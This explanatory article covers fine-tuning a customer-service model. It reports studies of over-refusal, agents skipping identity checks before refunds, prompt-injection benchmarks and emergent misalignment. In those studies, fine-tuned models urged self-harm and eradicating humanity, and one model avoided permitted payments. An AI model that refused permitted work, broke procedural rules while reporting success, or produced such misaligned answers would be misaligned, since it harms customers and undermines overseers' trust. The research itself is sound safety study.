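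| Refusal examples in training | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening refusal, then reasons | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Refusal only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Refusal in the middle of the reasons | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reasons, then refusal | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Reasons only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reasons only, in vague terms | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
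| Reasons only, naming the request | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Removing the opening refusal and keeping only the reasons raised one model's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 98 of 250 to about 178. Reasons that named the request raised it to 200. The other three models ranked the formats in the same order. They complied with 37% to 49% of the safe prompts with an opening refusal plus reasons, 65% to 75% with reasons only, and 72% to 83% with reasons that named the request. Adding reasons after a fixed opening brought no benefit on XSTest for three of the four models, which fits the idea that reasons placed there come too late to help.

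The increase in compliance with harmful prompts is harder to measure. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so Llama's increase from 0.02 to 0.06 is four more responses, which could easily be chance. Over all four models, compliance rose from 7 of 400 responses with the opening refusal to 18 with reasons only and 24 with reasons that named the request. That looks like a small real increase, though much of the apparent increase depends on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead of Llama 3.3 70B, the totals were 2, 4 and 6.

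Some harmful requests are disguised to get past a model's safety training. Models trained on refusals with reasons resisted these requests at least as well as models trained on refusals without reasons. On four benchmarks of such requests, Llama complied with an average of 25% of prompts after training on refusals without reasons, 21% after training on an opening refusal followed by reasons, and 20% after training on reasons only. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 27%, 16% and 15%.

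### Is it the wording or the repetition?

Kim and Kim also tested whether a regular opening lowers compliance even when it doesn't express refusal. They put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only response, and Llama's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.44, nearly as low as with the apology. The responses to the general instructions had no such opening, so the sentence could serve as a signal that a request belonged to the refused group.

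Varying the refusal helped but did not remove the problem. With 15 different refusal sentences in place of one, compliance was 0.55 on both XSTest and OKTest. Fifteen openings still form a recognisable group, and a model can learn to choose from that group in response to the same few words.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "money". They tested each model on 50 harmless questions for each of five words. When "shoot" was the chosen word, compliance with harmless "shoot" questions was 0.72, compared with 0.88 when none of the responses had the sentence. Compliance also fell for the other words, but the "money" result is weak because choosing a different word lowered compliance almost as much. Compliance with harmless "money" questions fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when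 "money" was the chosen word, and to 0.42 when any of the other four was. The paper describes results for the other words as comparable, which isn't true of "money".

Length doesn't explain the main result. Kim and Kim cut the reasons to their first sentence, which averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the bare refusals. After training on the shortened reasons, all four models still complied with many more safe prompts than after training on bare refusals. The ordering also held for models with 2 to 72 billion weights and for safety sets of up to 2,048 examples.

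The study doesn't show how much the wording of refusals matters once the dataset also contains harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, since its general instructions were not chosen to resemble refused requests. Contrast pairs might make a fixed opening less damaging, because alarming words in a request would no longer predict that opening.

A support desk also needs the customer to understand that the answer is no, which these benchmarks don't measure. A response that only explains why an action is risky can sound like advice on how to do it carefully. The clerk can open with a reason that names the request and makes the refusal clear, as in "Delivery addresses are available only for orders on your own account, and 58131 isn't one of them." If a plain "so I can't share it" is still needed, it should come after the reason.

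A refusal can come later in the response, but the text before it should not start to comply. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, examined 480 refusals of attack prompts by an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and found that the refusal words came within the first five tokens in 478 of them. A response that begins by disclosing an address is therefore unlikely to correct itself.

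### What a dataset of refusals alone teaches

Improving the wording of refusals can't make up for a lack of example answers in the training data. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. In one experiment, they trained it on about 40,000 refusals and no other examples.

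After training, the model refused 85% of harmful political requests, up from 9%. Although all the training requests were political, the share of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, the model refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

A model can fit a dataset made up only of refusals by refusing every request. A model that did this would score 0%, so the score of 0.14% is weak evidence that the trained model had learned to recognise harm. A safety score needs an over-refusal score beside it, measured on the same version of the model. XSTest is still useful for measuring over-refusal, although Qwen3-8B's 2% before training suggests that the test is too easy for ranking many current models that have not been fine-tuned in this way.

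### Harmless requests that share the wording

Including ordinary answers keeps the model from learning to refuse everything, but it may still learn a narrower wrong rule, such as refusing any message about addresses. Suppose the shop has 2,000 demonstrations, of which 100 refuse to give out an address, 20 give customers their own address and 1,880 concern other subjects. Refusals make up 5% of the dataset but 83% of the responses to messages about addresses. As with label frequencies, a model that can't tell which address messages to refuse will move towards refusing them with a probability of 83%. Adding 10,000 answers to questions about parcel sizes would reduce refusals to less than 1% of the dataset but leave the 83% unchanged.

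Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful request without its harmful intent. For example, a request for help with fake customer testimonials also contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training a model to refuse the request can teach it to link those phrases to refusing. To obtain the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to remove the harmful intent but keep the rest, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten request.

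A version of Llama 3 whose developer had removed most of its refusals refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before this training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Adding generic examples and giving them more weight lowered the rate to 71%, or 45% when the rewrites were reworded until they barely resembled the originals. The model therefore over-refused most when a harmless request was worded like the training requests.

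Xue and colleagues then compared about 22,000 harmless training examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 of their own, matched to the triggers. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3. A program detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
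| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Alarming but harmless requests from OR-Bench, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests from SorryBench, not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the 248 examples gave far better results on harmless requests and somewhat worse results on harmful ones, but it did not restore normal behaviour. According to the paper's text, refusals of harmless requests fell below their level before training, but its own figures contradict this. In nine of ten comparisons across two models, the refusal rate stayed above that level, and in the tenth both rates were zero.

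A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems is also an unusually bad baseline. Lu and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca examples and reported much milder over-refusal, so generic examples don't always cause this much of it. The studies differ in their models, tests and training methods, and don't show which difference matters most.

López-Ávila and colleagues provide more careful evidence for matched examples. They turned harmful political requests into pairs of one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. For testing, they made 1,539 such pairs from a separate set of requests. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data reduced refusals of the harmless test requests from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

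The model answered 443 more harmless requests and refused 64 fewer harmful ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the change makes things worse when a wrongly answered request does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A shop that receives a hundred legitimate questions about addresses for every attempt to get somebody else's address would still benefit from the change at a much higher ratio of harm.

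For the harmless examples in that experiment, the trainer replaced the ordinary SFT loss with a penalty for moving away from the model's original output probabilities. This suits a model that already answers those requests well, but it would not teach the model a shop's own way of answering. The results come from one topic and mostly from one model, so the 4.16% figure can't be assumed to hold for another dataset.

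### How many refusals and how many answers

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the proportions more systematically. They paired harmful requests with safe responses, and alarming but mostly harmless requests with helpful ones. Starting from a Llama model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, they first used only the harmful requests. Raising the number of these examples from 600 to 1,800 reduced unsafe responses from 2.75% to 0.70%, with little improvement after the first 1,000. Over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13% over this range, though earlier work had warned that it would increase with more than 2,000 examples.

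Li and colleagues then added 600 to 1,400 harmless requests to 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 harmful ones. With 1,200 harmful requests, over-refusal fell from 12.0% without harmless examples to 4.0% with 600 and 1.4% with 1,200. Unsafe responses rose from 0.85% to 1.45%, then fell to 1.10%. They chose 1,200 of each.

The results don't establish that equal numbers are best. The over-refusal test had 500 requests, so 1.4% is seven wrong refusals, and a similar mixture with 1,000 harmful and 1,400 harmless examples had five. The first 600 harmless examples helped most, cutting wrong refusals from 60 to 20, and another 600 removed 13 more.

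These low rates were also measured on requests from the same sources as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested their final models on prompts from elsewhere, the Llama model refused 34.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and a Qwen model refused 18.8%. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high in the final runs. Still, someone who had seen only the 1.4% rate would have expected a much better result.

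A comparison at a fixed dataset size shows what each half contributes. The figures are for Llama, averaged over several benchmarks.

| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Alarming but harmless requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The shop could reasonably start with equal numbers of refusals and answers to similar-looking requests. The numbers should be balanced within each subject, because answers about discounts won't correct over-refusal of address questions. The desk should also compare the token counts of refusals and answers, since longer responses get more weight when the trainer averages over tokens.

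### A flat refusal, a policy or a partial answer

Suppose a customer who received a gift asks for the sender's address to post a thank-you card. The purpose is friendly, but the shop's rule still forbids sharing the address. The demonstrated response could take one of three forms.

A flat refusal, such as "I can't help with that," is short and easy to write, but it doesn't show the model which part of the request caused the refusal. In Kim and Kim's results, flat refusals led to more over-refusal than reasons alone and to less resistance to disguised requests. For models that reason before answering, López-Ávila and colleagues cite earlier work in which short template refusals restored safety but substantially damaged reasoning.

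The second form has the model reason from a written policy before it responds. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it to train its o-series reasoning models. A model receives a request with the relevant safety policy, then writes reasoning that applies the policy, followed by a response. Another model, which also sees the policy, filters out poor examples. The trainer then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes on the request, the reasoning and the response, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. After this, the trainer uses reinforcement learning to train the model further.

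For the thank-you card, the demonstrated reasoning might be that account 204 placed the order, the customer is signed in to account 377, and the policy allows sharing addresses only for the customer's own orders. This makes the relevant difference explicit, whereas the model would have to infer it from a bare refusal. It also makes each example longer, and clerks must check the reasoning too, because it can state the rule correctly but get the record wrong. Removing the policy from the prompt makes the prompt shorter, but any later change to the rule then requires new training, as with the 14-day refund rule.

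A safe partial answer declines only the harmful part of a request. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions with GPT-5. Earlier refusal training mostly taught models to answer fully or refuse, depending on whether the request was harmful. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the response is safe. It penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards safe responses for being helpful, including by offering useful alternatives when the model has to decline. This suits requests with both harmless and harmful uses, where a general explanation may be fine but detailed instructions would not be.

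OpenAI reported that the change made its models safer and more helpful. These are the company's own results. The training also included reinforcement learning, so the results don't show what demonstrations of partial answers would achieve alone. Both caveats also apply to its results for deliberative alignment.

Li and colleagues used demonstrations closer to this third form. They instructed a model to answer the harmless parts of a request, decline anything directly harmful and offer a lawful way to reach the same goal. For example, if a parent asks how to track a child's social media accounts, the response suggests following the accounts openly. The trained models tended to copy this pattern on other requests, but the study did not compare partial answers with flat refusals to the same requests, so its results don't show how much the partial answers contributed.

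If the whole request is harmless, a partial answer is over-refusal. In an example from Kim and Kim, the response to a question about how to shoot a goal in football begins with an apology that a language model has no body, then gives some tips. A model trained on many partial answers might add such hedges everywhere, so the dataset also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with complete and direct answers.

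For the thank-you card, the partial answer would explain that the address is private and suggest asking the sender directly. It could offer to forward a message only if the context shows that the shop does this. It must also avoid small disclosures such as "I can't give you the street, but it's in Leeds", which sounds careful but still breaks the rule.

### One order, two customers

For a contrast pair, the shop can state its rule more precisely: the model may give a delivery address only to the account that placed the order. In both examples, the system message states this rule and the order record shows that account 204 placed order 58131 for delivery to 12 Mill Lane. Both customers ask, "Where is order 58131 being delivered?" The only difference is the account they are signed in to.

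| Signed-in account | Demonstrated response |
|---|---|
| 204 | Order 58131 is going to 12 Mill Lane. |
| 377 | Delivery addresses are available only for orders on your own account, and 58131 isn't one of them. If somebody ordered this for you, they can check the address from their account. |

The two messages are identical, so no word in them can predict the refusal. The second response is worded to be true whether or not order 58131 exists. A reply such as "that order belongs to another customer" would let a stranger find out which order numbers are real.

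From one pair, the model could still learn a wrong rule, such as refusing every request from account 377 or trusting anyone who claims to own an order. More examples can exclude these rules.

| Signed-in account | Message | Response | Rule excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | Where is my order 58140 going? (Account 377 placed it.) | Give the address | Always refuse account 377 |
| 204 | I need to track down exactly where 58131 is being sent! | Give the address | Refuse alarming wording |
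| 377 | 58131 is mine, I just used my wife's account. Could you kindly confirm the address? | Decline, and suggest signing in to that account | Accept any claim of ownership |
| 377 | Is 58131 going to Mill Lane? | Decline to confirm or deny | Refuse only open questions |

The last row matters because a customer could otherwise find the address by asking about one street after another. The response must be the same whether the guess is right or wrong, since a model that denies wrong guesses but declines to comment on right ones reveals the correct street. The desk should write this example twice, once with the correct street and once with another, and vary the account numbers, streets and wording across the examples.

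A program can enforce the same rule by removing the address from the context unless the signed-in account placed the order. The model then can't disclose the address from the record, even if later training on unrelated tasks weakens its refusals. It still needs demonstrations to learn how to reply, because a model that finds no address may invent one or tell the customer that the order has none. The records in these demonstrations should omit the address wherever the program would. The response to account 377 can stay as it is, because it gives the rule as the reason and makes no claim about what the model can see.

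## Examples that look right and are wrong

The shop has a rule for refunds similar to its rule about addresses. The model must confirm that a customer owns an order before it pays out. It asks for the postcode on the order and calls a tool that compares the answer with the record. In one case from the shop's archive, a customer asks for £42.00 back on order 58131. The clerk issues the refund and only then asks for the postcode, which the customer gives correctly. The right customer received the right amount, so a program that compares the accounts with the expected result finds nothing wrong. But the clerk issued the refund without knowing who was asking, and would have paid a stranger in the same way.

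A trajectory is the full record of such a task, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. A procedural violation is a step that breaks a stated rule, whether or not the final result is right.

If the desk uses this trajectory as a demonstration, the loss has a term for every response token but none for the outcome or the rule. Suppose each tool's name is one token and, after reading the request, the model gives the identity tool a probability of 0.7 and the refund tool 0.2. The archived case demonstrates the refund tool, at a loss of 1.61, while a correct demonstration would have a loss of 0.36. Training pushes harder on a token the further its probability is from 1, so the wrong example moves the model more than a right one would. The closing sentence, which tells the customer that the money is on its way, has the same effect in the wrong demonstration as in the correct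 one.

If 20 of the shop's 100 refund demonstrations skip the check and nothing in the context distinguishes them from the other 80, training moves the model's probability of skipping the check towards 20%. In the same way, training moves the probability of each label towards its frequency in the demonstrations.

### How often a good outcome hides a broken rule

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool for finding such steps. It uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an assistant's system prompt and tool descriptions, and to compare each trajectory with them. They ran it on 424 trajectories from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The benchmark's own score depends on the final state of the database and on what the assistant tells the customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older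 Anthropic model, got a perfect score on 58 trajectories, but AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

Many of the violations were minor. Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message 449 times, which the rules forbid. This accounts for 62% of its 723 recorded violations and occurred in 128 of its 140 trajectories, so this one rule may explain most of the 48. In 11 cases, Claude did a sum itself instead of calling the required calculator. For example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

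Some of the marks against Claude weren't based on a stated rule. In one trajectory, Claude cancelled two duplicate flights as the customer had asked, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, a step AgentPex had generated itself when predicting a plan for the task.

o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, made a mistake more like the shop's refund. Seven times, it changed a customer's account without confirming who the customer was, which neither of the other two models did. It still had the best average score of the three for following the required order of steps, at 80.6 out of 100, while Claude scored 59.2. An average over all rules can therefore rank a model that skips identity checks above one that is merely chatty, so a desk that screens its archive this way should count violations of each important rule separately.

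AgentPex seems accurate enough for that job. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of its reported violations by hand and found no false alarms. Of the ten extracted rules they checked, nine were right and one was missing its condition. A missing condition could matter a good deal to the shop. Its rule "confirm the customer's identity" applies only to refunds and account details, and without that condition AgentPex would flag every answer about opening hours. Screening cost about two cents a trajectory, so 10,000 archived cases would cost about $190 at the same prices.

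In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) checked each tool call with a program instead of a language model and found far lower rates. On the airline tasks from τ²-bench, 1 of 152 successful trajectories broke a rule. Yu also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does banking, travel and office tasks while the tool results contain planted false instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. There, 71 of 570 successful trajectories broke a rule.

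| Successful trajectories | Rules counted | Broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three kinds of customer service | Extracted from the prompts, including format and tone | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Airline tasks, forbidden calls blocked | 16 handwritten rules on tool calls | 1 of 152 (0.7%) |
| Airline tasks, nothing blocked | The same 16 rules | 10 of 189 (5%) |
| AgentDojo | Compiled from a one-page policy for each subject | 71 of 570 (12%) |

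The choice of rules explains much of the gap. For the airline alone, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps, and a tactless remark could break one of them. Yu's 16 rules cover only tool calls. The figure of 1 in 152 also comes from runs in which the program blocked forbidden calls. When it blocked nothing, 10 of 189 successful runs broke a rule. Another model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B, broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful runs, also without blocking.

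The airline benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so an assistant that makes a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task too. But skipping an identity check doesn't change the final database, so an assistant can skip it and still pass. A low violation rate among successful airline trajectories is therefore poor evidence about violations in the shop's refunds.

A checker can also be wrong. In 26 of the 71 AgentDojo cases, it blocked the action that the user had requested. One banking rule, for example, blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's history. It blocked a payment that was part of the task. Without these 26 cases, the rate falls from 12% to 8%. Yu recommends running the checker over a model's successful trajectories before training and reading every requested action it blocks. At the shop, a rule that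 customers must state their order number would block valid refunds to signed-in customers who have only one order.

### What filtering achieved

The obvious use for a working checker is to discard bad examples. Yu had Qwen3-8B attempt the AgentDojo tasks many times, then trained it with LoRA on different selections of its own trajectories. The table shows how it did on tasks left out of training, when the tool results contained planted instructions and nothing blocked forbidden calls.

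| Training | Violating trajectories | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| SFT on successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| SFT on compliant successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| The same, then preference training with no violations among the rejected examples | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| The same, with violations in 55% of the rejected examples | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
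| The same, with violations in all of them | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Training on successes alone lowered the violation rate somewhat, to 30.8%. Removing the successes that broke a rule lowered it only two more points, to 28.8%, a difference of about five of the 240 test trajectories. The first figure comes from a single training run and the second is an average of three runs that varied by about two points, so the filter may have had no effect.

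One reason is that most of the successes were already compliant. Another is that a filter can't create examples. In situations where the model nearly always breaks the rule, it produces few compliant successes, so the filtered dataset contains few examples of those situations. Plain SFT also makes no use of the violations.

The drop to 10.3% required preference training. Each pair contained a compliant trajectory and a violating one from the same task, cut off immediately after the message with the forbidden call. The method, called direct preference optimisation, reduces the loss

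$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the change in the log-probability of the compliant trajectory since this stage of training began, $\Delta_r$ is the same for the violating one, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Yu set $\beta$, which controls the strength of the comparison, to 0.1. At the start both changes are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the compliant trajectory by 2 and lowers the violating one by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. Unlike plain SFT, this loss gives the trainer a direct reason to make the forbidden call less likely.

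The rate fell because the rejected examples included violations. It stayed at 31.9% when the rejected examples were failures that broke no rule, and it fell steadily as the share of violations among them rose. The set without violations had only 73 pairs, compared with 113 in the set with violations, but cutting the violating pairs to 73 didn't weaken their effect.

The result is less impressive because part of the model's compliance was avoidance, which is similar to over-refusal. On the banking tasks left out of training, its permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. The compliant training examples contained no payments, because the checker had wrongly refused the only successful ones. On travel tasks that required the model to change something, its success rate fell from 64.3% to zero, even though the training runs included 25 legitimate uses of the necessary tool.

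Good examples alone helped more on the airline tasks, where a larger model produced most of the examples. After SFT on successful examples that followed the rules, the share of database changes that broke a rule fell from 88.5% to 40.9%, while the share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.3%. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because half of the 20 test tasks had also appeared in training and the model attempted far fewer changes. After preference training in this setting, the model made no database changes at all in 60 test conversations.

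A team that only uses SFT can still learn from a violation, because it shows where a demonstration is missing. If a clerk in an archived transcript paid a refund before asking for the postcode, the team can cut the transcript just before the payment and write the postcode request as the response. Masking only the payment isn't enough, because the model would still train on asking for the postcode after the refund has been paid.

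The corrected case also needs contrast pairs. In one, the context shows that the customer has already passed the check, and the model should issue the refund at once. In another, the postcode is wrong, and the model should decline. Without the first, the model may learn to ask every customer for a postcode twice, or to avoid refunds as Yu's model avoided payments.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

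The same fault can be hidden in a demonstration's reasoning. In a good demonstration for the returned kettle, the reasoning is that the refund is 20 days late and the limit is 14 days, so the label is "disputed charge". In a bad one, the reasoning is that the customer is furious and furious customers dispute charges. Both end in the right label, so a filter that compares labels with a clerk's keeps both.

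The flawed reasoning is much longer than the label, so the model trains mostly on the reasoning. When a calm customer reports a late refund, that reasoning leads the model to the wrong label.

Training examples can contain hidden faults that nobody added deliberately. In the escalation study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the trained model often reached the right decision using an accuracy figure it had invented. If a team selected that model's responses with correct decisions and trained another model on them, it would teach the new model to invent figures.

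*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example from software. Two assistants answer a question about a program's code identically, but one searched the files and the other answered from memory. The second will be wrong whenever the code differs from what the model remembers, and a reader won't be able to detect the error from the answer alone.

Their framework describes a correct procedure as a list of constraints, each with a weight. A trajectory's score is

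$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken constraints}}{\text{total weight of all constraints}}$$

For a refund, the shop might give a weight of 3 to confirming identity first, 2 to paying the amount on record and 1 to leaving a note for the accounts team. The archived case breaks only the identity rule, so it earns 3 of 6 points and scores 0.5. Partial scores help compare models, but a team selecting demonstrations should reject any that break the identity rule, whatever their score.

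Elkoussy and Perez used the score as half of the reward in reinforcement learning. On types of task held out of training, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights improved by 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance. This suggests that correct procedure and correct answers can support each other, though the evidence for SFT is only indirect. The tasks were artificial, with tools that performed integer arithmetic under names such as "tool_a". The reward also included the correctness of the answer and its similarity to a model solution, so the improvement can't be attributed to the compliance score alone.

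They require every name, number and file path in an answer to appear in some tool result, and the shop could easily adopt a similar constraint. A short program could list every date, amount and order number in the desk's demonstrations that the context doesn't contain. It would catch an invented refund date but not the argument about the furious customer, since everything in that argument is in the message.

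In those cases, a reviewer can test the written reason on the other half of a contrast pair. For the kettle, the other half is the same message sent on 28 February and labelled "return". Reasoning from lateness leads to "return", but reasoning from anger still leads to "disputed charge". The reviewer can then rewrite reasoning that fails the test and keep the label.

### How many wrong examples a dataset can bear

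The effect of wrong examples depends on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025), Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on about 11,000 instructions, after corrupting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the responses. Some responses had their letters or words in reverse order. Others answered a different question, or confidently contradicted the facts or the request.

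When a quarter of the responses had their letters reversed, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the models' grammar collapsed, which any team would notice. Only the 12 instruction-tuned models were trained on false answers. Their grammar stayed at 95% to 100% even when every response was false, but their accuracy fell to about 25% at high levels of contamination. Better models learned the falsehoods more readily. Checking whether a trained model writes well therefore won't reveal that its demonstrations contained false answers.

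Irrelevant answers did less harm than false ones at first, and they had little effect on most models until nearly all the responses were irrelevant. A model can learn to contradict from consistently false answers, whereas randomly chosen answers have no useful connection to their questions. Scaria and colleagues compared the models with versions that had not been fine-tuned, rather than with versions trained on clean data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the decline. The lowest error rate they tested, 25%, is also much higher than that of most shops' archives.

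Errors in responses also matter more than errors in requests. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three small or old models on data with wrong labels, typos or bad grammar. The table shows their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative.

| Training data | GPT-2 | Qwen2 0.5B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% of labels wrong | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
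| 30% of labels wrong | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% of labels wrong | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |
| Typing errors in 40% of reviews | 90.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Grammar errors in 40% of reviews | 91.4% | 94.3% | 93.8% |

Llama 2 did better with 30% of its labels wrong than with none, which shows how much a single result can vary by chance. The overall pattern is still clear, and similar tests on question answering and translation mostly show it too. The desk's time is better spent checking labels than correcting customers' spelling mistakes, especially since real messages will also contain them.

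Models can tolerate some wrong labels if the errors are random. With two possible labels and 20% of them wrong, training moves the right one towards a probability of 0.8, so always picking the more likely label adds no mistakes. In principle this works until half the labels are wrong, but Qwen2's accuracy with 40% wrong shows that real models fall well short of that limit, probably because they memorise some of the wrong labels.

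Random errors in the training labels lower a model's confidence, even when they look harmless. If the desk escalates every message labelled with confidence below 0.875, a model trained with 20% random errors would cause it to escalate messages that the model had labelled correctly.

Clerks' mistakes are rarely random. Suppose 80 of 1,000 demonstrations concern refunds more than 14 days late. In one version of the dataset, a careless typist gets 80 labels wrong at random, so about 92% of the labels are right for every kind of message. In another, a clerk who never heard of the 14-day rule labels all 80 late refunds "return" and makes no other mistakes. Both datasets have an 8% error rate. The first would probably produce a usable model, but the second teaches the wrong rule for late refunds, and no example contradicts it.

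A random check of 100 demonstrations would find about eight errors in either dataset, so the reviewer should also record what kind of message each error concerns. Errors spread across eight subjects suggest carelessness, but if all eight concern late refunds, somebody has to relabel every demonstration about late refunds.

### When narrow data changes a model broadly

Wrong examples can also change how a model behaves on subjects the dataset never mentions. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on responses containing code with undisclosed security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick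 money and argued for the eradication of humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

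Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of one model wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun. They counted a model as misaligned if its completions scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code.

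GPT-4o again showed the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of the two runs.

The models had mostly learned to write insecure code before the misalignment appeared. At the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment, they had acquired 93% of that skill on average, so a team that stops training early may avoid the problem. For DeepSeek-V3.1, however, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. Some misalignment may also be present before it reaches statistical significance.

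The results on a second dataset are much less reassuring. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average about 39% of the way through training. No saved version had both 90% of the trained skill and normal behaviour. Some of this misalignment may be the trained skill itself, because several test sentences concern people's safety. Domingues and colleagues' definition excludes such overlaps, since it covers only new behaviour outside the subject of the training data.

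Every example in the harmful dataset was bad in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when a shop's archive contains a few refunds in the wrong order. The shop has more reason to worry if most of its examples share a fault, for instance if clerks routinely misled customers about their right to a refund.

*Why it happens*

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on harmful responses strengthens a malicious character that then appears everywhere. Its supporters have found directions in the model's activations that increase or reduce the behaviour. A second explanation is that the behaviour comes from the intention implied by the data, since somebody who supplies unsafe code without a warning is probably deceiving the user. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results,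 in which GPT-4o changed more on tests of deception and truthfulness than on their general test. A third explanation is that the training process itself causes the behaviour, including through the loss of earlier safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the malicious-character explanation. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the model's activations for each test question were to those for the training requests. The closer a question was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They did not find this pattern when they instead prompted a model to behave badly.

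Researchers changed the format of three datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into program code. Misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. If all harmful data strengthened the same character, changing the format shouldn't matter so much. The direction they extracted from a model trained on medical advice closely resembled the one from financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but had almost no similarity to the one from insecure code (−0.04).

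This is good evidence against a single direction shared by every case, but weaker evidence against a learned character in general, because different datasets might bring out different characters. The correlation also comes from whichever layer of each model gave the best result. In the three advice datasets, the questions closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, so they left more room for a bad answer.

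In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a lower loss on harmful data usually went with more misalignment elsewhere. They trained a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, and none gave a clearly safer model at the same loss. This agrees with the medical results and suggests that it may be hard for a model to learn the task without the side effect.

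Researchers also trained on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website, to rule out traits passed on by the model that had written the other examples. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most popular answers caused it to a lesser degree. Bad content can't explain the misalignment from popular answers, which is more consistent with a partial loss of earlier safety training.

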